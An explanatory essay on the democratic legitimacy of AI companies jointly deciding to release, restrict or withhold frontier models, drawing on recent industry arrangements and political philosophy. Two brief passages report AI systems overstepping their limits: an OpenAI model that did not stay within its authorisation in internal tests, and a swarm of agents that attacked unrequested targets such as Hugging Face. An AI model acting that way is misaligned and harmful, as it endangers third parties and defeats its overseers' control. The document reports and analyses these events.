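# The democratic legitimacy of AI companies jointly deciding which frontier models to release

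## What a joint release decision is and what legitimacy means

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. So far, the company that built a new system has usually decided alone who may use it, but competitors can also decide together. The question of democratic legitimacy is whether they have any right to do so when the decision affects people who never appointed them.

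Suppose four competing developers each have a model that can find and exploit software flaws, or expect to have one within months. Given the code of a hospital's records system, such a model can find a weakness and write a working attack. The four agree to withhold these models from the public and supply them only to organisations they select, mainly large software makers, so that these can repair their code before criminals get comparable models. No legislature asked for the agreement. The small firm that wrote the hospital's records system was not selected, and it cannot buy a similar model elsewhere because no other company has one.

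The four may have chosen well, but that would not explain what entitled them to choose for the hospital. Real events have come close to this. In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, gave a model of this kind to selected firms under the name Project Glasswing. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan by three leading developers for a joint standards body without government oversight.

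### Frontier models and the four forms of release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so a rule about frontier models will cover different systems next year than it does now. Dangerous abilities can emerge from general improvements. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, the Glasswing model, to find software flaws; *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that the ability emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. The same model also does a great deal of useful work, and a developer cannot always sell the useful abilities without the dangerous ones. Sometimes a developer can limit the dangerous abilities. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that the Chinese developer Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its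 Hy4 model before releasing it.

A release decision is a decision to make a model or capability public, restrict it to chosen users, delay it, or withhold it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, but these four forms are enough for questions of authority.

"Public" covers two kinds of access. People may use the model through the company's own service, which the company can monitor and cut off, or they may download the model's weights. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* describes weights as the billions of numerical settings developed from training data. A company cannot withdraw weights once it has published them, and Solaiman warns that users can then disable the safety controls.

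Restrictions on access also vary. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, one of the cases in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), opens stronger security tools to defenders whose identity OpenAI has verified and offers the most permissive ones by invitation only. Whether access depends on known criteria or on an invitation makes a large difference to outsiders.

A developer may delay a model by releasing it in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it studied the risks. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked twelve days after the first hosted release. A developer that withholds a model keeps it inside the organisation. In the extreme case, outsiders do not know that the model exists, so they cannot object to the decision to withhold it.

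### Four degrees of acting together

"Coordination" is a loose word for what companies do with one another, and it hides the differences that matter most.

In the least coordinated case, each company decides alone whether to release its own model. Companies may watch their rivals closely and all reach the same conclusion in the same month, but each stays free to change its mind. That freedom matters a great deal under US competition law. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that a developer pausing on its own initiative runs little legal risk, because the main rule against restraints of trade applies to agreements. A joint promise to delay releases looks much more like an unlawful restriction of output.

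Companies can go further and exchange information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the industry non-profit's member firms signed in March 2025 to share vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A company that learns of a danger from a rival may well hold back its own model, but it still makes that decision itself.

They can also adopt a common standard for how to test models, what to disclose, and which safeguards each level of danger requires. Each company then applies the standard to its own models. In November 2026, ten AI companies and six governments pledged to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that enforcement remains unclear. If the members of such an agreement commit never to release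 a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of hacking skill, whoever chose the threshold has decided many releases in advance.

In the most binding arrangements, companies constrain one another's decisions about a particular release. Felstead summarises one such scheme, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett call coordinated pausing. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying it. The other developers receive notice and stop work on similar models. Work resumes only after an investigation, and only if the models meet certain safety thresholds. If companies have committed to such a scheme, one may have to withhold a product because another company's model failed a test.

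A developer consortium is a body or standing agreement through which competing AI developers make decisions together. Developers form one when they set a common standard or make a pact about releases, but not when they only exchange information.

A pact on a particular release raises the question of authority most sharply. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that each company can slow its own work but not the work of the others. A pact gives the companies that power over one another, and nobody outside them has granted it. It also leaves a customer whom one developer refuses with no rival to turn to. Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), a conservative opinion piece against putting technology to a vote, relies on the free market to check what executives do, so its argument does not carry over to a pact, whatever it is worth for a single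 company.

Even without an agreement, a developer whose model is far ahead decides for everybody until someone catches up. Mythos Preview had such a lead on a US government test of the ability to write working exploits, where Mosk reports that it scored 57.2 and OpenAI's strongest model at the time scored 40.7.

### Power, authority and the right to decide

Philosophers developed most of the vocabulary of legitimacy with states in mind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) notes that recent writers tend to find that focus too narrow. The terms apply to companies with little adjustment.

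| Term | Meaning | Example from AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The ability to settle what others can do, whether or not they agree | A company that alone holds a model's weights can refuse the model to every hospital in the world. |
| Authority | A right to rule: to give directions that others should follow because of who gave them | A consortium votes for a delay, and a member that voted against it complies because it accepts that the vote settles the matter. |
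| Legitimacy | The quality that gives a body the right to decide for others, as distinct from the power to do so | An agency blocks a release under a law that an elected parliament passed for the purpose. |
| Perceived legitimacy | The extent to which people in fact accept a body's right to decide, whether or not it has that right | Most people tell a pollster that the developers were entitled to hold a model back. |
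| Accountability | A relation in which a body must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences | A developer must justify a release to a regulator that can fine it or order the model off the market. |

Philosophers say a body has de facto authority when it claims the right to decide and people go along with it, even if it lacks that right and so isn't legitimate. The consortium in the table has de facto authority over its members, who agreed to the vote, but it may have only power over the hospital, which agreed to nothing.

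Whether a decision is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is right. John Rawls holds that an institution can be legitimate but unjust, and Philip Pettit holds that a state which imposes its order in the wrong way is illegitimate, however just that order may be. By the same reasoning, the four companies may have drawn up the best possible list of recipients and still have had no right to do so.

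Accountability is the term that companies stretch most easily. A developer that records and publishes its reasons has made itself answerable, but Rosenbacke and colleagues reserve "accountability" for cases where the explanation can lead to a correction, remedy or sanction. In their account, outside evaluators can currently observe and warn but cannot stop anything.

### Trust without the right, and the right without trust

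The most trusted doctor in a town cannot close its schools. The public health officer can, even one whom hardly anybody likes.

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the political scientists Erman and Furendal attribute two kinds of influence to AI developers: people rely on them to judge what counts as knowledge about AI, and their market position gives them weight in economic and political decisions. Neither makes them what the paper calls democratic agents, who decide on behalf of others, since "no one has in fact authorized them to do so". Authorisation can be direct, as when voters elect the European Parliament, or indirect, as when elected governments appoint the European Commission. Company leaders sometimes concede that they lack it. When an interviewer asked in November 2026 who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's chief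 executive, Dario Amodei, answered "No one", according to Townhall. Such candour may win trust, but it does not authorise the companies to decide for others.

The companies' best reply is their expertise. A developer may see a jump in capability, or signs of biological or cyber misuse, that no customer could observe in time, and *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) therefore concedes that strong developer authority over release is often necessary. This is a good reason to let a developer stop its own model in an emergency. It is a weaker reason to let several developers stop each other's models, and it does not justify a permanent power to decide who gets access to which models. Fair internal procedures do not supply that justification either. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a private body that imitates courts and constitutions can improve how it uses its power without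 showing why it should hold that power.

A regulator properly set up by a parliament keeps its right to block a release even if the public thinks it is slow or too friendly with the industry. Public distrust will make its orders harder to enforce, but the right itself may weaken only if the suspicion turns out to be accurate.

One should read polls about AI narrowly for the same reason. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could come first. Those figures are hard to reconcile with any claim that the public has quietly accepted government by AI companies. But someone who wants a pause might well approve of a consortium's decision to withhold a model without approving of the consortium itself.

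### Both choices fall on people who did not choose

Releasing a model spreads risk beyond its users. According to Ding and Anderson, the security firm CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to attack organisations in 14 countries. An organisation could become a target without ever having used a DeepSeek product. It is harder to say how many of the attacks would have happened anyway with other tools.

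Withholding a model can do harm, so a cautious consortium should not withhold whenever it is in doubt. The best evidence for this is Mosk's study of Glasswing, which compared the firms that received the model with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get it. The chosen firms disclosed more than twice as many software flaws as before, an increase of about 36 per firm each month, and took no longer to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%. Firms without access, and the people who depend on their software, saw no comparable gain. Independent researchers who sell the flaws they find, and who had worked only on the chosen firms' code, reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and shifted to other vendors' products.

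Mosk acknowledges that the study has limits. Anthropic picked the firms, so the groups differed from the start, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. He could count the flaws that firms disclosed but not those that remained, and he could not see whether users installed the fixes. Those excluded must also have received some of the benefit, since people everywhere use software from Microsoft and Google. Even so, a private list of recipients appears to have shifted the balance of security between firms and between countries, and Mosk likens the restriction to an export control.

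The same difficulty arises among friendly countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that allied defenders need the same capabilities that justify restriction. Harm from releasing a model is also easier to see than harm from withholding it. A firm that is attacked usually finds out, but a firm that would have found the flaw first with a withheld model doesn't know this, so it has nothing to complain about. A body that hears only from people with complaints will therefore tend to underrate the harm from withholding.

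### The order in which to ask

People who claim to serve the public interest disagree about what it requires. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, conclude that the pressing questions are who decides, how the parties resolve disagreements, and how the deciders account for what they did. Anyone assessing a joint release decision has to answer a few questions of fact before those. The decision's results should come last, because an assessor who starts with them will be inclined to conclude that the companies had the authority to make any decision whose results look good.

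1. What did the companies decide: which model or capability, in which of the four forms, for how long, and can they reverse it?
2. How far did they act together, and could any one of them have gone its own way?
3. Who bears the consequences, including people in other countries and people who will never learn what they missed?
4. Is this the kind of decision that needs public authority at all?
5. If it does, who gave the companies that authority, and within what limits?
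6. Who took part, how did the companies reach the decision, and what came of it?
7. What must they disclose, and who can make them explain, change course or pay?
8. If nobody authorised them, does the urgency of the danger excuse them, and what brings the excuse to an end?
9. Would a mandate from a government, or a direct say for citizens, change any of these answers?

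## What AI companies have already decided, alone and together

As of early December 2026, no consortium of AI developers has binding power over releases. Companies have restricted, delayed and withheld their own models, but each acted alone. Their joint commitments mostly concern how each company runs its own safety checks. Three companies plan a standards body that could come closer to deciding releases.

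| Arrangement | Who decided | What they decided | Binding on | Who else took part | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Anthropic | To supply Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations | Anthropic | Nobody whose consent it needed | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | To release the model but reserve its strongest cyber functions for a few testers | OpenAI | Nobody whose consent it needed | OpenAI |
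| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | To shelve a planned public release | OpenAI | Nobody whose consent it needed | OpenAI |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Member companies | To share information about dangers | Members, on sharing only | No outside party to the agreement | Members |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Over 1,200 employees of AI companies | To ask the US government for an international initiative | Nobody | Two non-profits that helped to organise it | Nothing to reverse |
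| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive | To admit outside evaluators and to propose joint limits | Anthropic, on evaluators only | Rivals, who replied afterwards | Anthropic |
| Industry standards body, planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Nothing final | Nobody yet | White House officials, in earlier talks | The three companies |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies and President Trump | To set up controls and audits inside each company | The six, without legal force | Other technology executives, who attended | Any signatory, without penalty |
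| Paris call, November 2026 | Ten companies and six governments | To allow some outside testing and follow common standards | Signatories, with enforcement unclear | Open to new signatories | Signatories |

### Decisions that one company took alone

Anthropic chose which organisations received Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. It may have taken advice on the list, but a firm it left out had no vote on the choice and, given the model's lead over its competitors, no equal substitute.

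At the start of September, OpenAI announced that its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was its first model to cross the "critical" threshold for cyber risk in the company's own safety framework. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had set the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, and decided how to respond.

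Later that month OpenAI withheld a model from the public altogether. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests. Customers could still turn to a competitor, which they could not do under a joint pact.

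Anthropic's most recent decision was to delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. He denied that any incident had caused it and said that the company wanted stronger safeguards first. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that pretraining will start in January instead of November and that smaller-scale research continues. The decision concerns training, but it will also delay the model's release.

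No competitor had to follow. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Losing that time to competitors is the main practical reason a developer might prefer a joint delay to delaying alone. Some staff would go further than their employers have. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that many people who work at Anthropic or OpenAI think it has become unsafe to release the strongest models the two companies have in-house, and that some want to stop training new ones.

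A withheld model can still affect people outside the company. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy in the coming decades. Experts noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and the US government judged that such discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Outsiders could not use the models, so they depended on Anthropic to disclose what the models had found.

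### The Frontier Model Forum and the employees' letter

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese report on the newer plan for a standards body. The Forum works on safety and industry standards, but under its information-sharing agreement each member makes its own release decisions. Membership of the Forum is therefore not evidence that the members made a release decision together.

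The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The employees urged the US government to back an international initiative to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, and argued that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down alone.

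Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. It did not commit their companies to anything, and the signatories did not agree with one another. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. His preference points towards a consortium, whereas the letter was an appeal to a government.

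### Amodei's three steps and the rivals' replies

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, among them Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

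1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its systems and practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with due attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

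The second step would give the companies joint power over the pace of AI development. Amodei did not write about releases, but a joint limit on development partly decides in advance which models can reach the public. He named the step "Democratic Coordination" because the companies operate in democratic countries, not because voters or legislators would set the limits. He accepted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. He also argued that society must have a say in how people use AI and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. Having more time for debate would not entitle the companies to impose the slowdown.

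The rivals responded quickly and favorably. Business Today reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to bring in independent evaluators too, and that Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the call for stronger safeguards. Altman's promise covers only the first step, and their general support did not commit any of them to a limit on training or release. President Trump dismissed the safety concerns as a "hoax".

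By 30 November both leading companies had moved on to proposing binding limits. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with developers proving their safeguards before they cross each new threshold. Whoever set those thresholds and judged the proof would in effect be licensing new models. Amodei wanted Congress to give the government such a power, including the authority to block training or releases. He also asked for mandatory risk assessments and audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. His statement counts against relying on the companies' goodwill to uphold a release pact, especially since he was the one who proposed that they coordinate.

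### The planned standards body

The plan that looks most like a developer consortium began in public with a proposal from Hassabis. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, dates the proposal to 14 July. Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body for frontier AI rather than a new federal agency, and his model was FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms.

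Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first hoped to set up the body with the government. In 李's account, which relies on The Information's unnamed sources, the White House drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. If this account is accurate, the companies can fairly say that the White House knew of their plan and encouraged them to talk. But an unpublished request from officials falls well short of a public mandate, which would need a legal basis, a defined task and limits.

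On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was cooperating with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Altman reportedly told employees that the companies would have to create a standards body without relying on the US government to lead. On 24 September, The Information reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight.

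Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority's name is tentative and its target launch is late 2026 or early 2027. The Next Web, which published the article, had not independently verified The Information's report. No launch had been publicly reported by 4 December 2026, so the body should be treated as a plan. OpenAI acknowledged the talks, so they are well established, but most of the details below come from anonymous sources who spoke to a single outlet.

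According to those sources, the body would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors. The working group has not decided whether the body would also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources. Nobody has specified what enforcement powers the new body would have.

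Its membership is also undecided, which matters to outsiders because the body would write the criteria for which models need evaluation. 李 reports that the planners expect to leave Meta and many developers of openly available models out of the first round, but that the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Those developers might then face rules they had no part in writing. Some people in the industry fear that this would make the body a barrier to entry. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for a different reason and suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

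The working group has also discussed possible leaders for the body, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Some of the people discussed had not yet been approached. Former officials would bring experience and perhaps public trust, but not the authority of public office.

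None of the reported tasks includes the power to forbid a release, but a testing standard would amount to such a power if the members promised to withhold any model that failed it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September six companies signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and several others came to the meeting but did not sign.

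Each signatory promised four layers of control. The first is a set of technical controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls should also keep models from unintentionally hacking into systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

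All four layers concern what a company does with its own models. The outside auditor reports to the audited company's board, and none of the layers lets the auditor, the government or another signatory stop a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. One company's auditor may therefore pass a model that another company's auditor would have failed.

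The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If those meetings produce a common standard, the Accord will have created a developer consortium in the sense used here, though not yet one with a say over particular releases. The text also allows that governments may later write the measures into law. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the companies committed to the controls whether or not that happens.

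The Accord has no legal force, though Trump described it as "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Unlike a typical constitution, it does not specify who may decide what. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping to a self-regulatory framework for major AI developers.

The government did create a body to follow up. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that the administration's AI task force had formally adopted its charter. On 3 December the task force met the signatories, with Musk's side now attending as SpaceX, and they settled the Accord's first dates. CNA (2026) gives them in the words of the White House statement:

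- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They are also to announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The promise about the board committee is the weakest of these because it only sets a target date, which a company can miss without breaking its word. Breaking the firmer promises would have little consequence either. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the Accord carries no penalties for missing a date. The deadlines will still be useful to an assessor, because from January anyone can ask each of the six companies which auditor it hired and what that auditor may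 examine, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

### How far these arrangements are from a joint veto

Companies could block one another's releases only if each accepted a common threshold, promised to withhold any model that crossed it, and submitted to someone who could enforce the promise. So far they have made the most progress on the threshold. The planned standards body could write one, or the Accord's signatories could do so at their meetings.

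The Paris call for AI safety and security comes closest to a promise to withdraw a model. Its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, as well as the governments of Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. According to BetaKit, the companies pledged to give early warnings and shut down their systems when things go wrong, to prevent failures from spreading and to work out collective responses. Unlike the Accord's audits alone, the shutdown pledge covers models already in use, but each company appears to have promised only to shut down its own systems.

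Membership also differs among the three efforts. Anthropic and OpenAI are in all of them. Google is helping to plan the standards body and signed the Accord but not the Paris call, and Meta signed only the Accord. No Chinese developer signed the Accord. A pact limited to the companies in all three efforts would leave out several that could release a comparable model, so it might deny customers the safest suppliers without keeping a dangerous capability from the public.

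Meanwhile, US officials were still asking for the power to intervene. In November, a panel of experts recommended that California let state officials order an immediate shutdown when a developer refuses to contain a dangerous system. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes this as one of many recommendations that legislators could take up when they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Ya Libnan's article, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in Washington.

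## Does withholding or releasing a model need public authority?

Until a legislature decides otherwise, an AI company probably needs no public mandate for most release decisions it makes alone, because it is deciding what to sell. That argument is much weaker when competitors bind one another to a joint decision.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

A developer that declines to sell a model, much like a publisher that rejects a manuscript, does not owe a vote to the people it refuses. It built the model, nobody had an earlier claim to it, and a customer it turns away is no worse off than before the model existed. If the developer sells the model, ordinary law covers much of the harm. Customers can enforce their contracts, injured people can sue, and anyone who uses the model to break into a hospital's records commits a crime.

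The classic form of this defence is Robert Nozick's argument, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, against the idea that people have a right to a say in decisions that importantly affect their lives. In one of his examples, four men propose to a woman. Her choice will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. In another, the conductor Arturo Toscanini retires. His musicians may lose a good living, but they have no right to make him stay. In a third, an owner lends a group of people his bus for a year and tells them he will then take it back. They come to depend on it, but that gives them no say over the bus when the year ends. A company that withdraws a model on which customers have built their work could make the same argument, provided it had warned them that access was temporary.

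Nozick thinks owners should consider the people their decisions affect, but that those people have no right to take part in a decision unless it would violate their rights, as theft or assault would. He also thinks private people don't have to justify treating some people differently from others. A government has to explain why it favours one citizen over another, but a filmgoer who picks one cinema doesn't owe the owner of the cinema next door an explanation. On this view, Anthropic didn't owe an explanation to the firms it left out of Project Glasswing.

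A newer objection concerns the word "democratic". Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic*, contrasts pluralist democracy, in which people with very different values share control over how they are governed, with a homogenising kind, in which the majority imposes its values on everybody. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and votes on everything built there. Its Muslim residents would probably never get a mosque. He argues that if a quarter of the population likes an AI product and half hates it, the half has no right to abolish it. He also points out that more Americans think well than badly of Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, and he is glad that chatbots don't reflect this.

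Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, likewise opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. These objections are good reasons not to put every product feature to a vote, but they don't count against a law on dangerous models, which a legislature can pass without judging a chatbot's opinions.

Masley himself allows for such laws. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons, or technology that would make extremely powerful weapons easy to obtain. A model that can write working attacks on hospital systems is much closer to these cases than to a chatbot with unpopular views on the Civil War. Masley also worries about the concentration of wealth and power in the AI companies.

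### What changes when competitors agree

Nozick's book contains a possible reply to the complaint that several refusals add up to something worse than one. He argues that if one person is entitled to what she holds and another to what he holds, the two facts together need no further justification. By the same reasoning, if four developers each turn the hospital away for their own reasons, the four refusals together need no further justification.

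That is convincing only while the refusals stay separate. In a pact, each company gives up its freedom to change its mind on condition that the others do too. The pact therefore prevents the hospital from winning over the most willing of the four, which no single refusal could do.

Nozick writes that people who move to a private town have no right to a say in how the owner runs it if the owner acquired the land without violating the "Lockean proviso". Roughly, the proviso forbids taking unowned resources in a way that leaves other people worse off. The hospital can hardly use this proviso against a lone inventor, who has taken nothing that the hospital used to have. A pact among the only suppliers is harder to defend, because it leaves the hospital worse off than if they had kept competing. A strict libertarian can answer that the hospital never had a right to their competition and that companies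 may promise each other whatever they like. That answer is consistent, but it would equally justify an agreement among all the makers of a medicine not to sell it to one country.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) describes a dispute from early 2026 in which the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which had never happened to an American firm before, and Anthropic sued. Abiri credits Anthropic for resisting, but he thinks legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should settle such questions, rather than "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

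The property-rights defence covers Anthropic's refusal fairly well, because a government refused by one supplier can look for another. If every capable developer had promised the others to refuse, a few executives would have set limits on military policy until another developer caught up. Many people would welcome those limits, but they might not accept the same arrangement if the companies had agreed to withhold something they wanted the government to have.

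In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that economists who stop a majority from imposing a tariff are less bossing the majority around than preventing it from bossing consumers. Companies in such a pact could make a similar argument for denying a government a surveillance tool, but not for denying the model to the hospital, which wanted it to protect its own records.

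### The people a decision affects and the people it binds

Democratic theorists have two main principles for deciding who should have a say in a decision. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests the decision affects should have a say. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is good for: people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without it they are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control. Under the all-subjected principle, only those who must obey the resulting law or rule should have a say.

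The all-affected principle can't settle in advance who gets a say, because whom a decision affects depends on what the deciders choose, and even on which options they consider. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle must therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean nearly everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading and concludes that the principle then cannot draw the boundaries of a democratic body, which was its original purpose. It also points out that if people get a say because of their interests, it isn't obvious that everyone's say should be equal. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* describes a version in which influence is proportional to what each person has at stake. A hospital that might lose its patients'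 records would then have more influence over a model's release than someone who wants the model for a hobby.

Applied to release decisions, the two principles pick out very different groups:

| Decision | Who has a say if affected people do | Who has a say if only subjected people do |
|---|---|---|
| One company releases a model | Users, people whom misuse could harm, and people who benefit indirectly | Users, so far as the company's terms bind them |
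| Competitors agree on a common threshold and release what passes | The same people, for every model that passes | Member companies, and users under their terms |
| One company refuses to supply a model | Those it would have helped and those it would have endangered | Nobody outside the company |
| Competitors agree to refuse | The same people, with more at stake because they have no other supplier | Member companies, and arguably applicants who must meet shared conditions |

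The principles disagree most plainly about releases. If a hacker uses a released model to steal a patient's records, the patient suffers serious harm, but the developer never gave the patient an order. A defender of the all-subjected principle can reply that the patient already has a say by voting for the lawmakers who regulate hacking and AI. This reply is fair where those lawmakers have power over the developer, but it doesn't work for a patient in another country.

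Under the all-subjected principle, a firm can have a weaker claim to a say when the consortium refuses it a model than when the consortium offers it one with conditions, which is odd because the refusal treats the firm worse. Suppose the consortium offers the model to the small firm that wrote the hospital's software, on condition that the firm verifies its employees' identities, lets the consortium monitor its use and repairs every flaw within 30 days. The firm may decline, but it has no other supplier, so the conditions work much like regulation, and the firm can plausibly claim to be subject to the consortium's rules. If the consortium simply refuses, it demands nothing of the firm, so the firm cannot make that claim.

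Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct the most credible account of what it is to be subject to a law and find that it still has serious difficulties. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it in any case. Being bound by a rule then counts as one way of being affected, so the firm can still claim a say even when nobody has told it to do anything.

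This still doesn't account for Nozick's suitors, who are about as affected by a decision as anyone can be. Being affected gives someone good reason to ask who made a decision and why, but it does not by itself establish a right to help make it.

### What knowing best entitles a company to

The companies could concede all this and still argue that they should decide because nobody else can do it competently. In an essay, Publix describes and then contests a related belief that big technology companies may decide alone when and how to deploy AI, because only they have the know-how, resources and speed to win an arms race against undemocratic rivals. The companies do at least have the know-how, but two philosophers hold opposite views on what such knowledge entitles someone to.

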